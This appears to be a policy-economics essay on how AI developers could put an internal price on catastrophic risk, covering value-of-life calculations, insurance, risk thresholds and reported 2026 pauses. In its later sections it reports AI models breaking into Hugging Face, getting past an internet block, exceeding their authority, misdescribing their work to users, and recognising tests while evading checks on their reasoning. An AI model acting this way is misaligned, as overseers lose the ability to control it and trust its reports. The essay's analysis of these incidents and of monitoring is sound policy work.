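Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. A charge of $1 billion is about 1.4% of that. This is about fourteen times the share of Microsoft's revenue that its carbon fee would take at $15 a tonne, but a developer could bear it. The $80 billion charge is more than a year's revenue. As a shadow price, it would stop any release worth less than $80 billion to the developer, even though the added probability is ten times smaller than in the first column.

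### What a country should spend

Economists have used the same multiplication to ask how much a whole society should spend on reducing the risk. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he co-wrote found that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

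If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than US GDP per person of about $85,000. People can rationally pay more than a year's income because they are buying decades of life. But they would pay that much only if the spending removed the whole risk, and less if it removed only part of it.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe may happen. Without safety spending, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The person cares only about their own life. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

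| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from a range, such as zero to 2% for the starting risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or the spending did little. In the main version, for instance, the best amount would be zero if the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

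Economists can estimate the value of a life from decades of wage studies, but they have no data on how much safety a dollar buys. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP on AI safety would remove half of the removable risk or none of it, so the 8.1% is an average over Jones's guesses. In an interview reported by Gilson (2026), Jones says the best level of spending should be at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, although about 35% of his simulations gave a lower figure.

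In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether spending to prevent catastrophes would pass the cost-benefit test that US agencies apply to road safety rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

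If every person is equally likely to be among the dead, the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even on assumptions that they deliberately made unfavourable. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they think more realistic, a life worth $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

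To support the figure of 0.1 percentage points, they imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes their estimate more vivid but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would not be worth its cost if the true reduction in risk were half their estimate.

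Only about $10 billion of the package would go to AI safety and governance. By the same cautious calculation, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

Both papers set a budget for a whole country, but a developer needs a price it can apply to each decision. A developer could take from Jones a price of $100,000 per American for each percentage point of catastrophic risk. For 330 million people, this comes to $33 trillion per percentage point, or $3.3 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

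### A probability without a meter

No instrument measures the probability that a new AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, and no comparable catastrophe has happened from which to calculate a frequency. By contrast, companies can calculate their carbon emissions from fuel bills and meter readings, and Ford's engineers had records of past fires.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts of the most advanced AI systems face a worse problem than missing data, because they cannot list all the events whose probabilities they would want. By contrast, a regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver knows what liver damage is and what it costs, and needs to find out only how often the drug causes it. Some AI harms have happened, others have only been imagined, and no one has thought of the rest. An analyst who works only from past harms will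 miss the last two groups.

They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Their precedent is the American terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the southwest. The insurers could answer because they knew which buildings and workers they covered. But the programme told them to assume that the bomb had gone off, so this is a precedent for estimating L, not Δp.

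Without data, a developer would have to rely on expert opinion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 10% over a century, or about 1% a decade if spread evenly, which matches Jones's starting figure. Estimates of the chance of extinction range from near zero among sceptics to near certainty among some pessimists. Shulman and Thornley also warn that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with slight changes in wording.

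Suppose a developer believes that its next model will add a thousandth to whatever risk of extinction already exists.

| Existing risk | Added probability | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion |

For extinction, the charge is larger than OpenAI's reported yearly revenue in every row, so the disagreement between these experts would not change the decision. The disagreement would matter for a disaster that killed 10 million people, where the same probabilities give charges of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

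A developer can also use the formula to work out how much a precaution would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Suppose that delaying a release by a month cost a developer a full month of OpenAI's revenue, about $5.8 billion. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a disaster with 10 million deaths by at least 1 in 17,000, or the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 14 million. Experts could reasonably argue about whether a delay would meet the first threshold. The second is not much help, because nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 14 million from one of 1 in a billion.

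### One developer's share

Even if experts agreed on the total risk from AI, a developer would still have to work out how much of it came from its own model. Suppose five developers can each release a model that helps amateurs make a virus. Once any of them does, the chance of a disaster with 10 million deaths rises by 1 in 10,000, and further releases don't raise it any more. The expected harm is $10 billion.

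| Rule for the charge | Charge to each developer | Total if all five release |
|---|---|---|
| The difference its own release makes, given that the others will release | $0 | $0 |
| An equal share | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| The full harm | $10 billion | $50 billion |

The first rule follows the formula exactly, and developers will find it the most attractive. In the Gilson interview, Jones describes how each laboratory reasons that slowing down would not change what happens, and that it may be safer than the others. If all five reason this way, they release the model and nobody pays for $10 billion of expected harm.

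Equal shares add up to the right total, and they would suit five developers that had agreed on a common price. For a developer acting alone, an equal share may be too high if its rivals are about to release, or too low if they would have waited. The right share depends on guesses about competitors, as estimates of carbon leakage do.

Shulman and Thornley point out another bias, which economists call the winner's curse. The developers that most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead with a release. Suppose the five developers estimate the full harm at $2 billion, $5 billion, $10 billion, $15 billion and $18 billion, and the release is worth $4 billion to each of them. Their estimates average the correct $10 billion, but only the developer with the $2 billion estimate goes ahead. A developer could guard against this by charging itself the average of several outside estimates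 instead of its own.

### A loss without a ceiling

In the two illustrations the number of deaths is fixed, but a real model could contribute to disasters of many sizes. The developer would have to add up the expected harm from all of them, and the total may keep growing as larger disasters are included. For example, if a disaster ten times larger is ten times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of expected harm.

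| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Every row adds the same amount, so the total depends on how many rows the analyst includes. If the probability fell a thousandfold with each row instead, the first row would account for about 99% of the total, and the analyst could ignore the rest.

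Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this problem can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. He gave very rough probabilities of 5% that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and 1% that it would exceed 20°C. People learn the odds of events from experience, but they have no experience of events this extreme. Because the odds are uncertain, the probability of ever-worse outcomes falls slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail. An extra dollar is also worth more to people who have lost nearly everything. When he combined the two, the expected value of a dollar saved for the worst cases grew without limit.

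To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to impose something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The result then depended heavily on that figure, potentially more than on the discount rate. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the problem arises only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet.

If only living people count, the harm from an AI disaster has a ceiling, because it cannot kill more than about 8 billion people. At $10 million each, that ceiling is roughly 700 times the world's yearly output. Counting people who have not been born removes the ceiling. In Jones's model, adding a single future generation nearly doubles the best level of spending on reducing the risk. Counting every generation that might ever live would add far more, and a developer that did so would release nothing. Shulman and Thornley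 reject that approach for governments because it would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

The ceiling also depends on whose lives count and for how much. The $80 billion charge for extinction amounts to $10 from each person on Earth to avoid a 1 in a million chance of death. Many people could not afford that rate. If the value of a life were proportional to income, the worldwide average would be about $1.5 million and the charge about $12 billion. Critics would object that this makes it cheaper to endanger the poor. If a developer counted only American lives, as Shulman and Thornley do in their main calculation, the charge would be $3.3 billion.

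### What a delay costs other people

Holding back a model may also delay some benefits. Suppose releasing a model would make a drug that saves 500 lives a month available one month sooner. Delaying the release by a month would then lead to 500 deaths. The delay is worthwhile if it avoids 8,000 expected deaths, but not if it avoids only 100, as in the first illustration.

In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates. The high value of life makes the charge large, but it also makes medical breakthroughs valuable.

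A developer that subtracts benefits from its charge can easily subtract too much. Its revenue forecast already includes what customers pay for some of those benefits, so only the benefits that nobody pays the developer for should reduce the charge. The developer also has to make the same assumption about its rivals when it counts harms and when it counts benefits. If it leaves out the harm because someone else would release a similar model anyway, it must also leave out a benefit such as a new drug, since the other model would have helped to find it.

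### Prices from insurers and investors

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so an insurance premium could be a more reliable measure of risk than a developer's own estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways in which insurers have made their customers safer, including inspecting them, setting conditions for cover and paying for safety research. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but he also describes insurers that underpriced their cover to win customers. Insurance can also make customers less careful, because the insurer bears the loss.

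A liability premium cannot reflect the full harm from a catastrophe because no firm can pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its possible debts exceed its assets. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes a $100 trillion disaster, it can pay for at most 1% of the damage. If the disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, the developer's expected payout is at most $10 million, while the expected harm is $1 billion.

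Ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes, and Trout does not expect insurers to start covering them unprompted. He wants governments to require the leading developers to buy this cover, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to worry about how careful the others were.

Catastrophe bonds are another way to get outsiders to price the risk. Investors put up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens, and they receive a high yearly payment, the coupon, if it does not. Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand another four to six times that amount for taking the risk, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers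 each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The 2% is an assumption, but the price of a real bond would be some evidence of what investors believed. The extra payment on past catastrophe bonds has been about two to five times the expected loss. An investor who saw an AI bond paying 12% could therefore infer an expected loss of 2% to 4% a year, a much narrower range than experts give for extinction. The range might be wider for AI, because a disaster bad enough to cancel the bond would probably also lower the price of AI shares, and investors who held both would want more compensation.

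The bond's coupon would not reflect how bad a disaster might be, because a $500 million bond pays out the same sum whether the disaster costs $500 million or kills 10 million people. If the bond paid out only for a disaster that killed 10 million people, and the chance of one was 1 in 100,000 a year, investors would expect to lose just $5,000 a year. Nobody would collect after human extinction, so no investor would demand extra for that risk. AI Frontiers suggests linking the coupon to an independent rating of each developer's safety practices, which could reward safer conduct even though the coupon could not measure the full harm.

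### A price that meets a risk limit

A developer could avoid putting a monetary value on lives by choosing the largest risk it will accept and working out what internal price would keep it within that limit, as some firms do with carbon targets. Suppose a new model would add a 20-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the developer's limit is 5 in a million. It needs to remove 15 in a million and has four measures available.

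| Measure | Chances in a million removed | Total cost | Cost per chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 5 | $10 million | $2 million |
| Monitoring of users | 6 | $60 million | $10 million |
| Release to approved customers only | 4 | $200 million | $50 million |
| Six-month delay | 3 | $3 billion | $1 billion |

The first three measures meet the limit, so the price consistent with it is $50 million for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The damage price for the same chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people is $100 million, which would lead to the same three measures. For extinction it is $80 billion, and at that price the developer should also delay.

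This method still requires someone to estimate how much each measure reduces the risk. It can also put a value on a life without stating it. If the catastrophe is extinction, each one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A developer that meets its limit and turns down the delay is declining to spend $125,000 per expected death prevented, less than the $200,000 per death in Ford's memo.

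### When a limit works better than a price

Instead of working out a price from the limit, the developer could forbid any release that exceeds it. Several developers have written such limits, called risk thresholds, into their safety policies. The economic case for choosing a limit over a price comes from Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

If everyone knew all the costs and damages, a tax of $350 a batch and a limit of seven batches would have the same effect on the dye works. They differ when someone gets the costs wrong. Suppose each batch earns the works $200 more than the official thought. The works would then dye nine batches under the tax, because the ninth earns $400, but still only seven under the limit.

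If every batch does $350 of damage, nine is the right number, and the limit of seven wastes $200 of net gain. But if the fish survive seven batches and an eighth wipes them out, the tax fails to prevent the loss of a fishery worth $50,000, while the limit prevents it at a cost of $900 in forgone profit.

Weitzman turned this into a formula. Write B″ for the curvature of the benefits of a cleaner river, which is negative because each further improvement is worth less than the last. Write C″ for the curvature of the cost of cleaning it, and σ² for the uncertainty about that cost. The advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

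Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″².

A limit is better when Δ is negative, which happens when benefits curve more sharply than costs. Weitzman's example is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, since some can fly more cheaply than others. But if the rescuers offer a price per flight and set it slightly too low, too few planes will come.

Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula, so being unsure how bad a catastrophe would be is not in itself a reason to prefer a limit. Weitzman added one exception, for cases where precautions tend to cost most when they are most valuable. This may well apply to AI, because an unusually capable model is more dangerous than its predecessors and also costs more to hold back when customers want it and rivals are close behind. A developer guided by a price would then cut back on precautions when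 they were most valuable.

The expected harm from a catastrophe rises in a straight line with its probability. Moving from 1 chance in a million to 2 adds as much expected harm as moving from 2 to 3. B″ is therefore zero, and a price is the better choice under Weitzman's formula, so a developer that could measure the probability should use one.

Developers can't measure the risk itself, so they have to control things they can observe, such as whether a model passes a test of knowledge about dangerous viruses. The damage may rise very steeply with that knowledge. A model that explains half the steps for making a virus might add almost no risk, while one that explains all of them might add a great deal. Weitzman also noted that a price is at a disadvantage when an exact amount is hard to measure but it is easy to check whether the amount has passed a certain point. His example was pollution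 seeping from open-pit mines, where requiring a cleaner technology is easier than metering the seepage.

Weitzman's formula compares a single choice of tax with a single choice of limit, and it leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. A firm that sets its carbon price too low this year can raise it next year, after the extra emissions have done a little more damage, but a developer that underprices the risk of extinction may not get a chance to correct it. When Baldursson et al. (2004) added irreversibility to the comparison, their results differed from the simpler model's, so the formula may not settle the question for AI. Weitzman thought a price was more dangerous than a limit when nobody knew the shape of the curves, because a badly set price can miss its target by an enormous amount.

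Limits have weaknesses too. Weitzman stressed that an official needs the same information to choose the right limit as to choose the right price. Prices work better than limits when many independent firms have different costs, because the firms that can cut most cheaply cut the most. This advantage matters less for advanced AI, which only a few companies develop.

A limit also gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once it is met, so a developer might use a limit and a price together. Suppose the developer in the last table has bought the first three measures and is exactly at its limit of 5 chances in a million. An engineer then finds a way to remove 2 of those chances for $20 million each. Under the limit alone, the developer has no reason to spend the $40 million, but it will if it also charges itself $100 million for each remaining chance in a million.

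## Whether AI developers would keep to such a price

No AI developer appears to have published an internal price on catastrophic risk. One could exist in private, since lawyers mindful of past jury verdicts against carmakers might advise a developer not to write such a figure down. In public, developers rely on safety policies that tell them when to stop or add protection. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), and new laws increasingly use these policies to hold companies accountable. How firmly developers have kept to them is the best available guide to how they would treat a price.

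### Thresholds that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. A model is High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well, and promises to halt development until it has specified them. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

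The framework does not quantify "sufficiently". The closest thing to a price is OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If 3,000 casualties are as bad as $300 billion in damage, each casualty is valued at $100 million, about ten times the value of a statistical life. OpenAI probably did not intend its definition to imply an exchange rate.

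The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, publicly admit that it is relaxing its safeguards, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. The risk condition may be easy to meet, because once one model that helps amateurs make a virus is available, a second adds little risk. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but that limit depends on how weak the rival's are.

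Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. The first version of its policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite wrote that the old policy had wrongly given the impression that Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that.

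In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the promises about delay depend on competitors. The first two rows below apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of everyone | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
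| All competitors at that level can show strong safety | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and some are careless.

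These clauses work like an internal carbon price that a firm lowers when its competitors do not have one. As with carbon, leakage can justify using a lower price when deciding whether to hold back a model, but not when deciding on a safeguard that customers never notice, such as monitoring a model during training.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The policy requires reasons, but not a probability or a sum of money. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report.

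A few developers might have safety budgets, but a budget fixes how much a company spends, whatever each dollar achieves. A company can use a price to decide which precautions are worth buying. Anthropic's policy makes one officer responsible for ensuring that safety work has "sufficient resources" but doesn't specify an amount.

### The pauses of 2026

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work.

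| When | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold |
| September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training got past a block on internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and released a successor on 17 November |
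| By November | Anthropic delayed a stage of training and suspended some tests that gave models internet access |

The August entries come from Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the 11 days from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes Anthropic's measures. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow its releases.

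So developers do sometimes bear a cost for safety that no law clearly demands. But the pauses are weaker evidence of concern for strangers than they look. OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, when politicians and customers were watching, so concern for its reputation could explain much of the decision. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was unhappy with how well the model it held back kept to what it was authorised to do and with how it described its work to users. A company that sells software agents would want to fix those faults even if it cared only about sales.

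The pauses were also short. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, meets OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to company safety documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released it with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The framework allows this if OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough, so in practice the threshold has delayed releases but not prevented them.

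By 24 November neither company had announced a general halt. Exame reports that staff at both were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued two days earlier for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can control them reliably.

### Inferring a price from a pause

A delayed model implies a price for risk, much as better boilers imply one for a tonne of carbon. If the delay costs C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, the developer has acted as if the risk were worth at least

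C / Δp

per unit of probability. A delay that it considered and rejected would give an upper limit in the same way.

Suppose that GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5% during its delay of about two months. On the reported revenue of $70 billion a year, the delay cost about $580 million. The implied price depends on how much risk the delay avoided.

| Fall in the chance of a catastrophe | Implied price per one-in-a-million chance |
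|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $58 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $580 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $5.8 billion |

For a disaster that kills 10 million people, the damage price is $100 million for each one-in-a-million chance of the disaster. So the same delay might mean a developer is paying a seventeenth of the damage price or 58 times the damage price.

OpenAI has not published what the delay cost, and the 5% is a guess for the sake of the example. OpenAI's engineers and chips could work on the next version during the delay, which would have lowered the cost. The delay also benefited the company itself. If it saved OpenAI $400 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the company paid only $180 million to protect other people.

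The missing risk figure is a bigger problem. Nobody has published an estimate of how much any of these pauses lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and for GPT-6.1 Astra the answer may be close to zero. An agent that exceeds its authority while preparing a spreadsheet is a nuisance, but it may have nothing to do with the risk of mass death. Dividing the cost of a pause by a risk reduction of nearly zero would make OpenAI appear willing to pay an extremely high price to reduce that risk.

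The cost of monitoring is fairly clear. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system, which checks each fragment of text a model produces, adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI now requires the system whenever it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A training run that used $500 million of computing would cost another $100 million to monitor. If OpenAI also published how often the system raises alarms and how often they are genuine, outsiders could at least estimate the cost of catching each real incident.

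### A charge inside a developer

A developer that wanted a price would first have to choose which decisions to charge for. Charging only for releases would miss the risk from unreleased models, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to the public. A charge could apply at each of those reviews and before any large training run.

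Suppose a product team wants to release a model that would earn $400 million. A separate group estimates that the release would add 6 chances in a million of a catastrophe. The price is $50 million for each chance in a million, which kept the developer within its risk limit in the earlier example, so the charge is $300 million. The team could check the identity of customers who ask for detailed help with virology, which would lose it $60 million in sales but remove 4 of the 6 chances. That saves $200 million in charges, so the team adds the checks. After paying $100 million for the remaining risk, it is $240 million ahead.

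The board, or a committee that does not answer to the product teams, would set the price once a year, before anyone knew which models it would apply to. At ExxonMobil, planners could replace the default carbon cost with a lower one, and an AI developer's managers would have an even stronger reason to try to do the same.

The estimators need a baseline against which to measure the risk a model adds. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists four: what a human could do, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. The same release might add 6 chances in a million compared with the models of 2023, 2 compared with the company's last model and none compared with a rival's. The charge would be $300 million, $100 million or nothing. The company's previous model is probably the best choice because, although each charge is small,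 the charges add up to cover the full increase in risk over time.

The money could go into a fund for safety research. As with any internal fee, the charge would work only if it affected the people making the decision. A company could tie their bonuses to it, or collect it in computing time, which most AI researchers want more of. A team would notice immediately if it had to give 500 of its 10,000 chips to the safety researchers for three months.

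### What a price adds to a threshold

The price gave the product team a reason to check its customers. Under a limit of 10 chances in a million and no price, the team could have released the model without any checks and kept the whole $400 million.

A price also makes trade-offs visible. Without one, the team that protects a developer's computers might spend $200 million to remove a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, while another team refuses to spend $5 million to remove the same chance from its product. Nobody would notice, because neither team has to express its decision in a common unit. Outsiders, who can now only agree or disagree with Anthropic's opinion that benefits justify risks, could compare a published price with the damage a catastrophe would do and see whether the price fell in a year when rivals were catching up.

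One objection is that the risk estimates are too uncertain to use in calculating a charge. If estimates of the added risk run from 0.06 to 600 chances in a million, the charge runs from $3 million to $30 billion, and whether the model is worth releasing depends on which estimate the developer uses.

A price can still rank precautions when the estimates are wrong, which partly answers this objection. If the estimators exaggerate every risk tenfold, outside testing will still cost less per unit of risk removed than a six-month delay. The developer then knows which precautions to take first, but not how many to take. Thresholds also depend on a guess, since whoever decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk has judged how much risk is left, though they don't have to write that judgment down.

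Estimators would also face pressure to lower their estimates. At $50 million per chance in a million, a manager who persuades them to go from 6 to 5 saves the team $50 million. A limit would create pressure less often, but it would be stronger. With a limit of 5, the same change would let the whole $400 million release go ahead, while lowering an estimate from 4 to 3 would gain nothing. The price seems slightly safer, because smaller sums are less likely to make people dishonest, but this is a guess.

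Estimators can be wrong even when no one is pressuring them. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, and Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer could test its estimators by asking them to predict events that do happen, such as attempts to get past a network block or successful attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Someone who always predicts too few of these should have less influence on the estimates for catastrophes, though skill at forecasting small incidents may not carry over to very large ones.

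The measurements may become less reliable as models improve. According to the safety documentation that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. A boiler, by contrast, burns the same amount of gas whether or not an inspector is there. A developer could add a surcharge when a model shows signs of recognising a test, but the size of the surcharge would be another guess.

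The last objection is that a team which has paid will feel entitled to the risk, as parents at the Haifa day-care centres may have felt entitled to arrive late. At $50 million per chance, a team might willingly pay for a small risk of human extinction, even though the damage price is $80 billion. A developer could guard against this by also keeping its limit on risk, so that no team could pay to release a model that exceeded it. It could also charge for every month a model stays in use, so that the team never finishes paying and always gains from making the model safer.

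### When rivals do not pay

Even a well-designed charge might not survive competition. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance that it causes a disaster. Developer i's performance pᵢ and safety sᵢ are

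pᵢ = B·Pᵢ^β and sᵢ = A·Sᵢ^α·pᵢ^(−θ),

where Pᵢ and Sᵢ are the computing it spends on each, and A, B, α and β describe how well that spending works. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. The developer wins with probability qᵢ, its share of everyone's performance, and avoids causing a disaster with probability sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ). In the main version, a disaster caused by any developer ruins the prize for all of them. If σ is the chance that nobody causes one, developer i's expected payoff is

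σqᵢ − (1 − σ)dᵢ − cost of computing.

The prize is worth 1, and dᵢ is what the developer loses in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues do not discuss internal prices, but an internal price would have the same effect as a higher dᵢ, because the developer would count other people's losses as its own.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose two developers have the same fixed amount of computing, and each divides it between performance and safety in the way that is best for it, given what the other does. Performance and safety each rise in proportion to the computing devoted to them, θ is zero, and a developer that put all its computing into safety would have odds of 100 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. These values are arbitrary, so only the pattern in the results matters.

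| Loss that each developer counts | Share spent on safety | Chance the first developer wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count 1 | 21% each | 50% | 8.8% |
| First counts 10, second counts 1 | 47% and 22% | 40% | 6.3% |
| Both count 10 | 47% each | 50% | 4.1% |

When only one developer adopts the price, it loses a fifth of its chance of winning, and the risk falls a little over half as much as it would if both adopted it. The rival spends slightly more on safety in response, because it is now ahead and can afford to.

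This would not hold for every developer. If the careful one started with a large lead, slowing down would narrow it. Jensen and colleagues find that a narrower lead can make both developers cut corners when safety greatly reduces performance. That somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to tie its promise to the size of its lead. But Anthropic treats its lead as a reason to delay, and judging by the model, the delay itself might use up the lead.

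They also find that making computing more expensive for everybody reduces the risk only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that safety gets harder quickly as performance improves. Otherwise developers respond to the higher cost by buying less safety. A charge on computing therefore can't simply replace a charge on risk, even though computing is much easier to measure.

### The argument for staying in the race

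Anthropic gives a stronger reason against one developer keeping to such a price alone. It argues that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Elon Musk has made the argument more bluntly about his own company, xAI, concluding that "you can either be a spectator or a participant".

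Jensen and colleagues' model cannot be used to test this, because developers in it cannot leave. Arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Suppose three developers are equally likely to win. The careful one has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the other two have a 5% chance each.

| | All three compete | The careful one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer can cause the disaster | 10.7% | 9.8% |
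| Only the winner can cause it | 3.7% | 5.0% |

When a careful developer leaves the race, the world becomes slightly safer if every developer adds its own danger, but more dangerous if only the winner matters. The risk of AI helping amateurs make a virus looks like the first case, since one careless release is enough. The risk of losing control of the first system that can improve itself looks more like the second. The argument for staying in the race is therefore much stronger for some risks than others, but developers usually apply it to all of them at once.

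A developer can also charge itself a price and stay in the race. A pause gives up all progress for a while, but a price rules out only the decisions that cost more than they are worth. Monitoring that adds 20% to the computing for a 90-day run would lengthen it by 18 days if the developer had no spare chips. OpenAI went nearly two months between its cancelled model and the replacement. It then claimed to beat Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic had slowed some of its own work too, so this does not show what happens to a developer that slows down when no rival does.

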